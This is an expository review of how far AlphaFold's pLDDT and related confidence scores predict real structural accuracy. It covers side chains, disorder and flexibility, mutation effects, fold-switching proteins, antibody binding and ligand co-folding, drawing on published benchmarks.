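AlphaFold 2's pLDDT estimates the accuracy of alpha carbon positions, so its usefulness for side chains depends on how often side chains and alpha carbons are accurate together. Terwilliger and colleagues tested this by placing each predicted side chain on the backbone of the deposited structure, so that a shifted domain would not count as a side-chain error. They excluded residues with pLDDT below 70 and those that touch a neighbouring molecule in the crystal.

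Of the remaining side chains, 20% differed from the deposited ones by at least 1.5 Å, and 7% both differed by that much and clearly contradicted the density map. Terwilliger and colleagues expect the true error rate to lie between 7% and 20%. In the same test on pairs of crystal structures, the corresponding rates were 6% and 2%. These rates cover all residues with pLDDT above 70, but the average pLDDT in the sample was 94, so most of the residues came from the top confidence band.

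DeepMind's tests point to a similar range, although the published figures don't quite agree. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues' figure of 80% correct implies that 20% of side chains with pLDDT above 90 are wrong, while Terwilliger and colleagues cite 7% from the same work.

AlphaFold does not seem to do better on the residues that matter most, even though evolution constrains them. Terwilliger and colleagues collected the 733 residues that the papers describing the structures mention by name. AlphaFold's side chains contradicted the map for 53 of them, again 7%.

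### Correlation with observed accuracy

*Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality* (Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin, 2024) compared pLDDT with lDDT, the score it is meant to predict, for 490 models of 26 single-chain targets from the 2022 CASP round. The correlation between a model's average pLDDT and its observed lDDT was 0.97. On average, pLDDT was slightly lower than the observed lDDT, but it was higher than the version of lDDT that includes side-chain atoms.

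The correlation of 0.97 for whole models is a poor guide to how well pLDDT predicts the accuracy of a single residue. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues compared pLDDT with measured accuracy for 2.76 million residues in recent PDB structures and found a correlation of 0.73, so pLDDT accounts for only about half of the variation in accuracy between residues (0.73² is 0.53). The scores were still well calibrated on average, as they were for whole chains. Whole models can reach a higher correlation because averaging over a chain cancels many of the individual errors. The wide range of difficulty among CASP targets also makes a high correlation easier to reach.

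Edmunds and colleagues ranked models from first to fifth by pLDDT and by observed lDDT. The two ranks matched in 34% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance, so the 0.97 does not mean that pLDDT can pick out the best of several similar models.

Agreement was weaker for complexes, at 0.67 for pLDDT and 0.70 for pTM. Both scores were much too high for some poor models, and in the worst case pLDDT exceeded the observed value by 74 points. pLDDT was generally too high partly because Edmunds and colleagues had to use the stricter all-atom measure for complexes.

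More recent tests give similar results. Hýsková, Maršálková and Šimeček (2026), in *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding*, ran AlphaFold 2 on 1,337 chains that entered the PDB between July 2022 and July 2024, after the model was trained. The median error per chain was 1.30 Å. Chains with a higher average pLDDT tended to have smaller errors (rank correlation −0.56), but there were "numerous cases" of incorrect structures with high scores. Their measure of error, like Terwilliger and colleagues', penalizes misplaced domains. Because pLDDT predicts only local accuracy, it could not have matched this measure perfectly even if every prediction had been right.

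AlphaFold 3's confidence scores seem more accurate than AlphaFold 2's. In *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, Fadini, Studer and Read (2025) judged entrants in the 2024 CASP round by the gap between pLDDT and observed lDDT. They chose the gap over a correlation because users read the actual values. All the best results came from groups that had used AlphaFold 3, and part of the improvement came from its separate scores for each atom. The general overview of CASP16, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, also reports that accuracy estimates have become more reliable. The error rates in the table above are for AlphaFold 2 and may be too high for AlphaFold 3.

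### A binding site of 15 residues

Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues list work on binding sites among the uses that benefit from high accuracy. Suppose a predicted site has 15 residues, all with pLDDT above 90, and each has a 10% chance of being more than 2 Å out of place. Such a site would contain 1.5 misplaced residues on average. If the errors are independent, about 79% of sites would contain at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79).

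This figure is high largely because a failure at any one of 15 residues counts. The same calculation gives 54% even with the 5% rate for pairs of crystal structures.

Errors in residue positions aren't independent, because bonds hold neighbouring alpha carbons about 3.8 Å apart, so one residue can rarely move far without moving others. In 7s5L, the predicted backbone was wrong for six residues in a row. Distortion and domain shifts move whole regions together. A few predictions are wrong on a larger scale. AlphaFold predicted the protein in entry 7e1d as a compact chain, but in the crystal two copies swap domains with each other.

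The effect of clustering depends on how many residues are right or wrong as a group. The middle row below assumes that the site consists of five such groups of three residues each.

| Assumption | Sites with at least one large error | Misplaced residues in an affected site |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 independent | 79% | 1.9 |
| Five groups of three | 41% | 3.7 |
| All 15 move together | 10% | 15 |

The overall average is 1.5 misplaced residues per site in every row. With stronger clustering, fewer sites are affected, but each affected site has more misplaced residues. The true share of affected sites is probably between 10% and 79%, and error rates for single residues can't narrow that range.

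The bottom row also includes some harmless cases. If a whole domain has shifted and the site lies inside it, the 15 residues keep their positions relative to one another and the chemist can still use the site. The same shift can ruin a site between two domains, so the chemist should also check PAE for such a site.

Side-chain errors may be the bigger problem, because side chains make many of the contacts with a drug. At Terwilliger and colleagues' lower rate of 7%, and again assuming independence, 66% of 15-residue sites would have at least one side chain that clearly contradicts the experimental data, compared with 26% for a pair of crystal structures. A shifted domain can't explain these errors, because the backbone is already in the right place.

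### When the errors matter

Whether most of AlphaFold's large errors have low pLDDT scores depends on the proteins. In Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, two thirds of the large errors were in residues that scored above 90, so a biologist who discarded everything below 90 would have kept those errors. Of every 100 residues, 86 scored above 90, and 10% of those, or 8.6, had large errors. The three lower bands together contributed only about 4.4.

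In the human proteome, about 36% of residues score above 90 and 42% score below 70. If the error rates in the table applied there, fewer than a tenth of the large errors would be in the top band. The real share is probably higher, because many low-scoring residues have no fixed position for AlphaFold to get wrong. Still, the reply is much stronger for a typical set of human proteins than for proteins that crystallize.

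Experimental models contain errors too. Hryc and Baker (2022), in *AlphaFold2 and CryoEM*, re-examined a published cryo-EM structure of a virus's main shell protein. The raw AlphaFold model fitted the map worse than the published structure, with a correlation of 0.54 against 0.64, but automatic refinement against the map raised its correlation to 0.77. In several stretches, the refined model's assignment of the sequence to the density differed from the published one by up to four residues, and the refined model agreed better with the map. In one loop, which had a pLDDT below 70, AlphaFold had placed parts up to 17 Å away from their published position, but there the map supported the published structure.

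A protein can also have more than one correct structure. *Crystal structure of domain of unknown function 507 (DUF507)* reports two crystal structures of the same protein that differ by 2.4 Å, mostly because one arm has rotated. The AlphaFold model is 1.2 Å from one and 2.8 Å from the other. Someone who had only the second structure would have judged the prediction much less accurate.

These examples show that a disagreement with the PDB is not always an error in AlphaFold's prediction, but they don't make a score above 90 equivalent to an experiment. Terwilliger and colleagues checked the disputed side chains directly against the maps, and the comparison between pairs of crystals already allows for some natural variation.

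For many purposes, though, an error of 2 Å does little harm. Distantly related proteins often differ by 2 to 3 Å, so a biologist who compares overall shapes to find relatives can tolerate such an error. In one case in *Assessing Structural Classification Using AlphaFold2 Models Through ECOD‐Based Comparative Analysis*, a predicted structure revealed a distant relationship that a sequence search had missed, and did about as well as the experimental structure. *Assessing Zymoseptoria tritici Candidate Effectors in the Non‐Host Nicotiana benthamiana*, a study of proteins from a wheat fungus, states without qualification that a pLDDT above 90 indicates accurate side chains. But a few wrong side chains would hardly affect the study's use of the models, which was to search for proteins of similar shape.

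Crystallographers can also use pLDDT without trusting any single residue, by giving confident parts of a model more weight when they fit it to experimental data. For AlphaFold 3 models in the 2024 CASP round, Fadini and colleagues found that weighting by pLDDT raised the models' expected usefulness for solving structures from 13.0 to 17.6 on their scale. But a chemist who docks a drug into a predicted pocket has no experimental data to catch a mistake with. A side chain 2 Å out of place can block the pocket or remove a contact the design depends on.

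## Low pLDDT read as disorder or flexibility

Biologists often take a low pLDDT to mean that the region is disordered, with no single stable shape, or at least that it moves a lot. Some teaching material encourages this reading. *Monomer structure prediction*, a cambiotraining course page, labels the top three score bands from "very high confidence" to "low confidence", but labels scores below 50 "likely disordered", which describes the protein rather than confidence in the prediction. Rennie and Oliver (2025), in *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*, describe the same band as "probably unstructured". That is a reasonable guess for a human protein, but low scores have other causes, and many disordered regions score high.

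### Causes of a low score

The EMBL-EBI course gives two explanations for low pLDDT in a region. The region may be naturally flexible or disordered, or it may have a predictable structure that AlphaFold 2 lacks the information to predict.

Often the missing information is related sequences. Rennie and Oliver note that when a protein has few known relatives, AlphaFold 2 can do worse than ESMFold, which works from a single sequence. Such a protein may still fold normally.

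A binding partner may also be missing. Some regions are loose on their own and fold only when they bind another molecule, or after the cell attaches a chemical group such as phosphate, which biologists call conditional folding. *Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2* (Alderson, Pritišanac and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a region of HIF-1α that has only low scores in the AlphaFold database but takes a definite shape when bound to its partner. Despite the low scores, the predicted structure roughly resembles that shape, with an error of 5.0 Å.

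A residue can also get a lower pLDDT because it touches a neighbouring domain that AlphaFold positions with low confidence, even if AlphaFold predicts the residue's own domain well. Proteopedia identifies such residues in a model of the enzyme methionine synthase and warns against calling them disordered.

Finally, AlphaFold sometimes just gets a stable structure wrong, and the low score is a correct warning.

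### How well low pLDDT detects disorder

DeepMind reported the link between low pLDDT and disorder in 2021, when it published its predictions for the human proteome. It had not trained the score to detect disorder, and the link probably comes from how disordered stretches evolve. Most of them align poorly with related sequences, so AlphaFold has little information to predict a structure from.

Low pLDDT is nevertheless a good predictor of disorder. *Intrinsic protein disorder and conditional folding in AlphaFoldDB* (Piovesan, Monzon and Tosatto, 2022) tested methods based on AlphaFold models on data from CAID, a community assessment of disorder predictors, and found them highly competitive.

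Alderson and colleagues compared pLDDT for human proteins with the output of SPOT-Disorder, a program that predicts disorder from sequence. Their percentages give a rough idea of how often the inference is right, and imply the following numbers for every 1,000 residues.

| SPOT-Disorder's prediction | pLDDT below 70 | pLDDT 70 or above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disordered | 281 | 47 | 328 |
| Ordered | 93 | 579 | 672 |
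| Total | 374 | 626 | 1,000 |

SPOT-Disorder predicts that about three quarters of the low-scoring residues (281 of 374) are disordered. If it is right, a biologist who called all of them disordered would be wrong about the other quarter.

SPOT-Disorder's predictions can also be wrong, so Alderson and colleagues also looked at 932 human regions from DisProt, a database of experimentally verified disorder. Nearly 30% of the residues in those regions score 70 or above, twice the share in the table. The cut-off would work even worse in the bacteria and archaea they examined, because most of the little disorder these organisms have appears to score high.

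### Disordered regions with high scores

Of the 3.5 million human residues that SPOT-Disorder classes as disordered, 14.3% have a pLDDT of at least 70 and 4.5% have a pLDDT of at least 90. More than half of these high-scoring residues belong to disordered stretches of 24 residues or longer, so they are not just stray residues at the edges of folded domains.

The high scores often reflect a shape that the region takes only under certain conditions. Nuclear magnetic resonance shows that α-synuclein, the protein that clumps together in Parkinson's disease, has no stable helices or strands when it is free in solution. AlphaFold confidently predicts a long helix, like the one the protein forms on the surface of lipid vesicles. Alderson and colleagues ran four disorder predictors on the sequence, and three classed the protein as mostly ordered, so a careful user who cross-checked AlphaFold's prediction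 against them would probably have become more convinced that the free protein is ordered.

AlphaFold's model of 4E-BP2, a protein that regulates the start of protein synthesis, combines parts of two forms that don't coexist, so the whole doesn't resemble any real structure. It contains four strands that form after the cell adds phosphate groups at several sites, and these match the experimental structure to within 0.35 Å. It also contains helices like those that form when the protein without phosphate binds its partner, eIF4E. AlphaFold can't have copied the strands from the experimental structure, because that structure came from nuclear magnetic resonance and DeepMind excluded such structures from training.

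Copying from the PDB doesn't explain most of these high scores either, since at most 4% of the high-scoring disordered regions have a similar sequence there. These regions have better alignments than low-scoring ones, with more positions conserved across species. The sequence of a region that has to fold against a partner can't change freely, and AlphaFold seems to pick up the resulting conservation.

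Alderson and colleagues therefore propose using high pLDDT to find conditional folders. In databases of regions known to fold conditionally, 58.9% of residues score at least 70, compared with 14.3% of predicted disordered residues overall. When they used pLDDT to separate known conditional folders from regions not known to fold, the area under the curve was 0.76, meaning that the conditional folder would score higher in about three out of four random pairs with one region from each group. This is useful for choosing which regions to test for a binding partner, but too weak to establish whether a particular region folds. About 41% of residues in the known conditional folders score below 70, so a low score doesn't show that a region never folds.

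Some high scores may have no such explanation. Ataxin-8 consists of one methionine followed by 79 glutamines, and AlphaFold models it as a single helix, scoring every residue in the helix above 90. Alderson and colleagues consider lone helices of this general kind physically plausible, but *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) describes helices of 100 to 300 residues, often with sharp bends, as a recurrent AlphaFold 2 error that frequently scores above 70. Sarti and Cazals designed a score, abstraqt, to catch such cases by checking whether the packing around each residue resembles that in plausible or implausible structures.

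### Near-predictive regions, pseudostructure and barbed wire

Bond (2025), in *Perspective on structure predictions of disorder*, observes that users tend either to read low-pLDDT regions as realistic pictures of the protein or to dismiss them as "spaghetti". Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, show that these regions fall into several types that users can tell apart by examining the coordinates.

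Their program first measures packing, the number of contacts per atom (leaving out hydrogens) in a window of five residues. It does not count contacts within the same helix or sheet or between close neighbours in the chain, so a helix counts as packed only if it touches something else. The threshold is 0.6 contacts per atom, or 0.35 for strands. The program then looks for backbone geometry that real proteins rarely have, such as twisted peptide bonds and distorted bond angles.

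| Mode | pLDDT | Packing | Geometry errors | What the coordinates are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 70 or above | high | rare | usually reliable |
| Unpacked high-pLDDT | 70 or above | low | rare | often a long helix that sticks out, in many cases a conditional folder |
| Near-predictive | below 70 | high | few | can be close to the real structure |
| Pseudostructure | below 70 | low | few | misleading fragments of helix or strand |
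| Barbed wire | below 70 | low | many | none |
| Unphysical | below 70 | high | many | little; the chain may pass through itself |

Barbed wire consists of wide, looping coils that touch almost nothing. Williams and colleagues suspect that it is a default arrangement filling the space between the parts AlphaFold could predict, rather than a prediction. In human proteins its pLDDT scores cluster around 35, so a cut-off of 50 removes most of it. Near-predictive residues outnumber barbed wire above about 50. Pseudostructure occurs throughout the range from 20 to 70, and pLDDT alone can't separate it from barbed wire or near-predictive residues.

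The best evidence for the near-predictive mode comes from the protein complex eukaryotic translation initiation factor 3. AlphaFold's model of its subunit M has very low confidence but aligns well with a cryo-EM structure, so the score was too low. It is unclear how often this happens. Williams and colleagues found 551 human predictions with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues, but only 35 had an experimental structure that covered many of the low-scoring residues. They describe the most striking matches and don't give an error rate.

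They also compared the modes with MobiDB, a database of disorder annotations. Barbed wire overlaps most with disorder, followed by pseudostructure and then near-predictive regions. Near-predictive regions contain relatively many segments that become ordered on binding, which may be one reason so few of these regions have experimental structures. In preliminary tests with nonsense sequences, AlphaFold 2 mostly produced pseudostructure, so barbed wire seems to depend on something more specific than the sequence being nonsense.

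The program is part of Phenix, software that crystallographers use to solve structures. By default it writes a file with only the predictive and near-predictive residues. A crystallographer can use this file as a starting model when too little of the prediction scores above 70. For difficult cases, Williams and colleagues recommend looking at the marked-up model instead of relying on the automatic selection.

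### Invented structure in AlphaFold 3

The signs of barbed wire apply only partly to AlphaFold 3, which can fill a disordered region with a neat, compact shape. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) explains that, to discourage this, its developers trained it partly on structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer. AlphaFold-Multimer predicts unstructured regions as extended loops, so AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same.

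Abramson and colleagues reported that invented structure typically has very low confidence. A user who checks pLDDT should then catch most of it.

*Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (Gopalan and Narayanan, 2025) is less reassuring. Gopalan and Narayanan ran AlphaFold 3 on 72 proteins from DisProt and compared each residue's pLDDT with the experimental annotation. The two disagreed for 32% of residues. They class 22% of all residues as hallucinations, and 18% of residues linked to biological processes. Because they judged order by pLDDT, a disordered residue counts as an error only when its score is high enough to suggest order. But the 22% also includes ordered residues that AlphaFold 3 treats as disordered, so the share of residues with invented structure that pLDDT fails to flag must be lower. Some of the high-scoring residues may also be conditional folders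 like those in α-synuclein.

### Whether pLDDT tracks flexibility

Flexibility is a matter of degree, and a folded protein can have stiff and mobile parts. Researchers measure it in two main ways. One is to simulate the motion of the atoms and record each residue's root-mean-square fluctuation (RMSF), its typical distance from its average position. The other is to use the B-factor that crystallographers report for each atom, which reflects how smeared out the atom is in the crystal. If motion were the only cause of smearing, the two would be related by

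B = (8π²/3) × RMSF²

A fluctuation of 0.5 Å would then give a B-factor of about 7, and one of 1 Å about 26.

Studies generally support a link between pLDDT and simulated motion. *AlphaFold2 models indicate that protein sequence determines both structure and dynamics* (Guo et al., 2022) argues from simulations, and from B-factors where available, that AlphaFold's output carries information about movement. *Effective Molecular Dynamics from Neural Network-Based Structure Prediction Models* compares pLDDT with 61.5 microseconds of simulated motion in 28 proteins. It measures local flexibility by how much a residue's distances to its nearest neighbours vary, which closely resembles what lDDT measures, so a link is likely to appear. *Reliable protein–protein docking with AlphaFold, Rosetta, and replica exchange* also treats pLDDT as a guide to flexibility, but tests it against how far each residue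 moves when a protein binds its partner.

Sarti and Cazals, however, cite a comparison with B-factors in which pLDDT did not correlate with local flexibility in globular proteins. They add that many low-scoring residues lie in the packed interior of a protein, where large movements are unlikely.

Both findings could be right, because the two methods cover different residues. The most mobile parts of a protein are not visible in a crystal structure and have no B-factor, so a B-factor study of globular proteins mostly compares residues with high pLDDT. A simulation can include floppy tails, which have low pLDDT and move a lot, and a few of these can produce a strong correlation across the whole protein. If so, pLDDT separates tails from folded domains, but a difference between 92 and 97 within a domain is a poor guide to which residue moves more.

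Simulations that start from AlphaFold models can also make a rigid region look flexible. If AlphaFold failed to fold the region and drew it as a loose loop, the loop will move around in the simulation, and a few microseconds are usually too short for it to fold correctly.

Researchers still infer flexibility from low pLDDT. *Integrating AlphaFold pLDDT Scores into CABS-flex for enhanced protein flexibility simulations* calls the relationship generally strong but not always straightforward, and builds pLDDT into a program that simulates flexibility. *Exploring the Structural Diversity and Evolution of the D1 Subunit*, a study of a photosynthesis protein, treats lower pLDDT as a sign of more movement. In its models, the scores below 40 are in extensions and insertions found only in particular sequences. Alignments contain the fewest related sequences for those regions, so missing information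 could explain the low scores as well as movement does.

### Two meanings in one number

A low pLDDT can mean that AlphaFold can't reliably predict the structure or that the protein has no single structure there. *Dynamic Protein Structure Paradox* (Niazi, 2026) draws the same distinction for structural evidence in general, separating whether a protein occupies many states from how well those states are known.

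pLDDT can't separate the two because it forecasts agreement with one reference structure. For a region with a stable shape, that forecast can be right or wrong. A fully disordered region has no reference structure, so there is no true lDDT for the forecast to match.

Protein kinases, a family of enzymes, are an intermediate case. The DFG motif, three residues in their active site, can point in or out. For the kinase ABL1, *Investigating the conformational landscape of AlphaFold2-predicted protein kinase structures* counts 27 crystal structures with the motif out, 9 with it in and 16 in between. Across AlphaFold's kinase models, confidence tends to be lower at the motif's phenylalanine. The crystal structures show that the motif has several well-defined positions, but a biologist with only the score could not distinguish this from disorder or a poor alignment.

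A biologist's next step depends on why the score is low. If related sequences or a binding partner are missing, adding them and rerunning the prediction may raise the score. If the region is disordered under all conditions, no extra input will reveal a stable shape, and trying to crystallize it would waste months. Alderson and colleagues recommend checking with nuclear magnetic resonance, which can show fairly quickly whether a region is folded, even before anyone has matched the signals to individual residues.

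## Confidence in a structure read as confidence about mutations, movement or binding

Most biologists want a predicted structure to help answer another question. A geneticist wants to know what a mutation does to the protein, a biophysicist how the protein moves, and a drug designer how tightly a molecule binds to it. AlphaFold learned its scores from PDB entries, which give atom positions, usually for only one of a protein's shapes, and don't include measurements of stability or binding strength. In most tests so far, the scores have been weak predictors of mutation effects and binding affinity, and for proteins with two folds, the wrong models can score higher. The scores are more useful for discarding bad designs.

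### Mutations

Someone studying a mutation might predict the protein's structure with and without it, and trust the comparison where pLDDT is high. Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026), in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, tested AlphaFold 3 on 6,967 pairs of proteins with known crystal structures, each pairing an original (wild-type) protein with a mutant that differs by one residue. Two crystal structures of the same protein never match exactly, so Liu and colleagues used only wild-type proteins with at least five structures and measured how much those structures differ from one another.

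For each residue, they compared its distances to its neighbours in two structures:

D = √[(1/N) × Σ (distance in structure 1 − distance in structure 2)²]

N is the number of neighbours. The ratio is the average D between mutant and wild type divided by the average D between wild-type structures. If repeat crystals of the wild type differ by 0.2 Å at some residue and the mutant differs from them by 0.4 Å, the ratio is 2, which is about the average found at the site of the mutation. Many mutations had a ratio near 1, meaning no detectable effect.

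Across all pairs, the predicted ratios correlated with the real ones at about 0.55. For mutations whose effect exceeded the normal variation by more than five standard deviations, the correlation fell to about 0.2. The correlation was about the same in every pLDDT band, and among predictions with a pLDDT of at least 90, it fell even faster as the effects grew. AlphaFold 3 did even worse on 181 mutants whose exact sequences were not in its training data.

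A test that didn't divide by normal variation would have hidden the problem, because it gives a correlation of about 0.75. But the differences between repeat crystals of the wild-type protein predict the mutant's deformation about as well, since some sites are loose and any two structures differ there. In one potassium channel, changing a single aspartate to asparagine clearly shifts the surrounding residues, but AlphaFold 3 predicted something close to the wild-type structure.

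A high pLDDT can be correct even when the prediction misses the effect of a mutation. lDDT checks whether local distances in the predicted structure match the true ones within four limits, the strictest of which is 0.5 Å. Suppose a mutation changes every local distance around a residue by 0.4 Å and AlphaFold returns the wild-type structure unchanged. Every distance is within all four limits, so the residue's true lDDT is 100, although the prediction shows none of the mutation's effect.

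Liu and colleagues blame AlphaFold 3's training. The model learned to reproduce one structure for each sequence, and the PDB has relatively few matched pairs to learn from about what a mutation changes. The study's sample probably leaves out some of the most damaging mutations, since a mutant has to fold well enough to crystallize.

pLDDT is even less a measure of stability, since a mutation can make a protein unfold more easily without changing its folded shape. In a 2022 test by Buel and Walters, which Liu and colleagues cite, AlphaFold 2 predicted nearly normal structures for mutants known to be unstable. Protein engineers now cite a 2023 study of single mutations, stability and function by Pak and colleagues as evidence that AlphaFold captures the energetic effects of mutations poorly. McBride and colleagues were more hopeful in a 2023 paper titled *AlphaFold2 can predict single-mutation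 effects*. The effects are changes in shape, so a reader who took the title to cover stability or disease would be mistaken. The predicted changes had a correlation with experiment of about 0.4 at the mutated residue and lower further away.

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, made much larger changes to protein sequences. They replaced up to 70% of the residues in each of 200 proteins with deliberately disruptive ones, such as large polar residues in place of small water-avoiding ones. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original overall fold for the average single-chain protein. AlphaFold 3's ranking score averaged 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced and 0.62 with 20%, both above the 0.6 that users commonly treat as high confidence.

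Nobody made these proteins in a laboratory, so their real structures are unknown. Some of the lightly mutated ones may fold normally, but it is hard to believe that most would after losing a fifth of their residues. The alignment may explain why the predictions were slow to change, because a search with a damaged sequence can still find relatives of the original protein, which point to the original fold. ESMFold, which uses no alignment, changed its predictions sooner, though Feldman and colleagues don't claim that its new structures are right.

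### Proteins that switch folds

Some proteins have two stable folds and switch between them, often when they bind a partner. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested AlphaFold on 92 of them. They ran AlphaFold 2 and 3 normally and tried two methods that alter the alignment to get more varied models from AlphaFold 2. In more than 280,000 models, they found both folds for 32 of the 92 proteins. The most successful method, AF-cluster, which runs AlphaFold 2 on small groups of similar sequences, found both for 18. AlphaFold 3 found both for only 7, even though the researchers included as many binding partners as its server allowed.

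The confidence scores made the search harder. About 30% of all AF-cluster models matched neither known fold, but the share was nearly 70% among the highest-ranked models. AF-cluster found the less common fold for 18 proteins, but that fold appeared among its high-quality models for only 7 of them. A biologist who kept the top-ranked models, as most users do, would have discarded real structures and kept a larger share of unconfirmed ones.

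Some of the unconfirmed models could be real shapes that nobody has observed yet, and other researchers have suggested that they are folding intermediates. Chakravarty and colleagues checked for intermediates where they could. Experiments and simulations show two for the bacterial enzyme PimA, and none of about 1,400 AF-cluster models resembled either. For RfaH, a bacterial protein that regulates transcription, AlphaFold-Multimer gave high confidence to a hybrid fold that doesn't match the intermediate seen in experiments. Neither result supports the suggestion, though two proteins are too few to settle the question for all 92.

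Later critics also tested AlphaFold with the kind of ranking that Roney and Ovchinnikov had used to order models of ordinary proteins almost perfectly. When given both folds of a switching protein, AlphaFold ranked the more stable one higher half the time, no better than chance. Roney and Ovchinnikov's success had encouraged the view that AlphaFold has learned something like an energy function, but telling a good model from a bad one is a different task from telling which of two real structures has the lower energy.

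The developers of AF-cluster had already reported that the confidence scores were unreliable for a handful of proteins with several shapes. Chakravarty and colleagues showed that the problem extends to a much larger set.

### Memorised structures

Both folds of all 92 proteins were in the PDB before DeepMind trained the version of AlphaFold 2 in the test, so the 32 successes may partly reflect memorization. Chakravarty and colleagues therefore generated about 280,000 more models for seven proteins whose second structure could not have been in the training data. AlphaFold captured one of the seven, the relative of *E. coli* RfaH with the most similar sequence, and both folds of *E. coli* RfaH were probably in the training data.

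Seven proteins is a small sample, and some cases are less clear than others. Five are relatives of RfaH. Another is BCCIPα, a human protein that nobody has shown to switch folds. AlphaFold predicted that it would have the structure of BCCIPβ, whose sequence is 80% identical but whose experimental structure is completely different. The last is Sa1, a designed protein that changes fold with temperature. A later sampling method found the Sa1 fold that AlphaFold missed, though the PDB already contained a related sequence with that fold.

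AF-cluster also produced the alternative, helical form for four of the five RfaH relatives, with an average pLDDT of 50 or less. But it produced the same form, again with low confidence, for two relatives that don't switch. A biologist couldn't tell from the scores which relatives switch.

A further experiment gives more direct evidence of memorization. The end domain of RfaH is helical when it packs against the rest of the protein, but folds into strands when researchers make it on its own. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 the sequence of this domain alone, with no related sequences and only one pass through the network, and all 25 models were helical. A single sequence can't show which positions change together, so the network had probably learned to associate this sequence with the helical structure in the PDB.

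If AlphaFold has partly memorized structures, its confidence might partly reflect how similar a protein is to its training data. Feldman and colleagues searched older PDB entries for the closest structural match to each of their 200 proteins. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3's ranking score correlated at 0.39 with the quality of that match. They interpret this as a sign that confidence reflects familiarity with the training set more than accuracy. But proteins with close matches are probably easier to predict, and if so, a score that perfectly tracked accuracy would also be higher for them. On unmutated proteins, the ranking score correlated with true accuracy at 0.59 for single chains and 0.72 for complexes, which is higher than its correlation with familiarity.

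### How tightly an antibody binds

To improve an antibody, drug developers make many variants and look for those that bind their target (the antigen) more tightly. If ipTM ranked the variants correctly, it would save them a lot of work. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Computational Models for Antibody–Antigen Binding Affinity*, collected 216,560 measurements from 16 experiments on 13 antibodies. Within each experiment, they correlated the variants' ranking by score with their ranking by measured binding.

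| Score | Program | Average correlation | Lowest and highest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ipTM | AlphaFold 3 | −0.02 | −0.53 to 0.23 |
| ipTM | Boltz-2 | 0.13 | −0.22 to 0.71 |
| ipTM | ESMFold2 | 0.07 | −0.17 to 0.28 |
| pLDDT at the interface | AlphaFold 3 | −0.06 | −0.54 to 0.25 |
| pLDDT at the interface | Boltz-2 | 0.11 | −0.44 to 0.57 |
| pLDDT at the interface | ESMFold2 | 0.01 | −0.28 to 0.16 |

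The average correlations are close to zero, but individual results vary widely. For variants of the influenza antibody CR6261, the correlation reached 0.71 with Boltz-2's ipTM but was −0.05 with AlphaFold 3's. A developer with a new antibody can't tell in advance which result to expect.

All the methods Zhao and colleagues tried predicted affinity poorly. The best, ProteinMPNN, which rates how well a sequence suits a given backbone, averaged only 0.29. ipTM has a further problem, because most variants of an antibody probably hold the antigen in much the same position. If so, the correct ipTM is nearly the same for all of them, however much their affinities differ.

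Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on mutations that make the protein BTK resistant to the drug fenebrutinib. They describe pLDDT as capturing energetic stability, yet they found that its correlation with the changes in affinity was 0.03. They reported this to argue for their own score, which had a correlation of 0.83. Zhao and colleagues also state explicitly that interface scores are not calibrated estimates of affinity.

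### Ligands in ruined binding sites

AlphaFold 3, Boltz and similar programs predict the structure of a protein and a small molecule together, which researchers call co-folding. The user supplies both, and the program returns a complex whether or not the two would bind in reality. Its confidence scores are about where the molecule sits in that complex.

Confidence scores for a structure are reasonably informative about whether that structure is right. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compared predictions with hundreds of experimental structures of one viral protein. AlphaFold 3's pLDDT for the ligand separated placements within 2 Å of the real one from worse ones with an area under the curve of 0.76. Boltz-2's separate affinity prediction scored 0.54 on the same task, close to chance. Readers can therefore also make the reverse mistake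 of treating predicted affinity as a good guide to whether the structure is right.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether co-folding programs still place a ligand in its pocket when it no longer has a reason to bind there. They changed all 11 residues in the enzyme CDK2 whose side chains touch its natural ligand, ATP. One version replaced them all with glycine, which has no real side chain. Another replaced them all with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket, and a third replaced each with a residue that has very different properties. The four programs tested mostly kept the ATP in or near its original place, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

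They then repeated the three changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. Before the changes, it placed the ligand correctly in 78% of the complexes with a confidence score above 80. Afterwards, it still put the ligand in the same place in 42% to 52%, depending on the change, so a high confidence score did not rule out the error.

A program that leaves a ligand in place after a mutation is not always wrong. When Masters and colleagues simulated the CDK2 examples, ATP was bound to the normal protein 61% of the time and to the glycine version 42% of the time, so a program that keeps ATP bound to the glycine version may be partly right. ATP did not stay bound to the other two versions at all. The simulations also cast doubt on an apparent success by Chai-1. It moved a glucose molecule out of its pocket as soon as Masters and colleagues added a single methyl group, which they describe as the expected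 response, but in their simulation the modified molecule stayed bound 81% of the time.

Masters and colleagues give the same explanation as for mutated folds. A protein with a few changed residues matches the same related sequences and known structures as before, so the program receives almost the same input. This can happen even if the program has not memorized the exact complex. The programs had trained on CDK2 with ATP, but three of the four also left the ligand in place in a MEK1 complex that was not in their training data.

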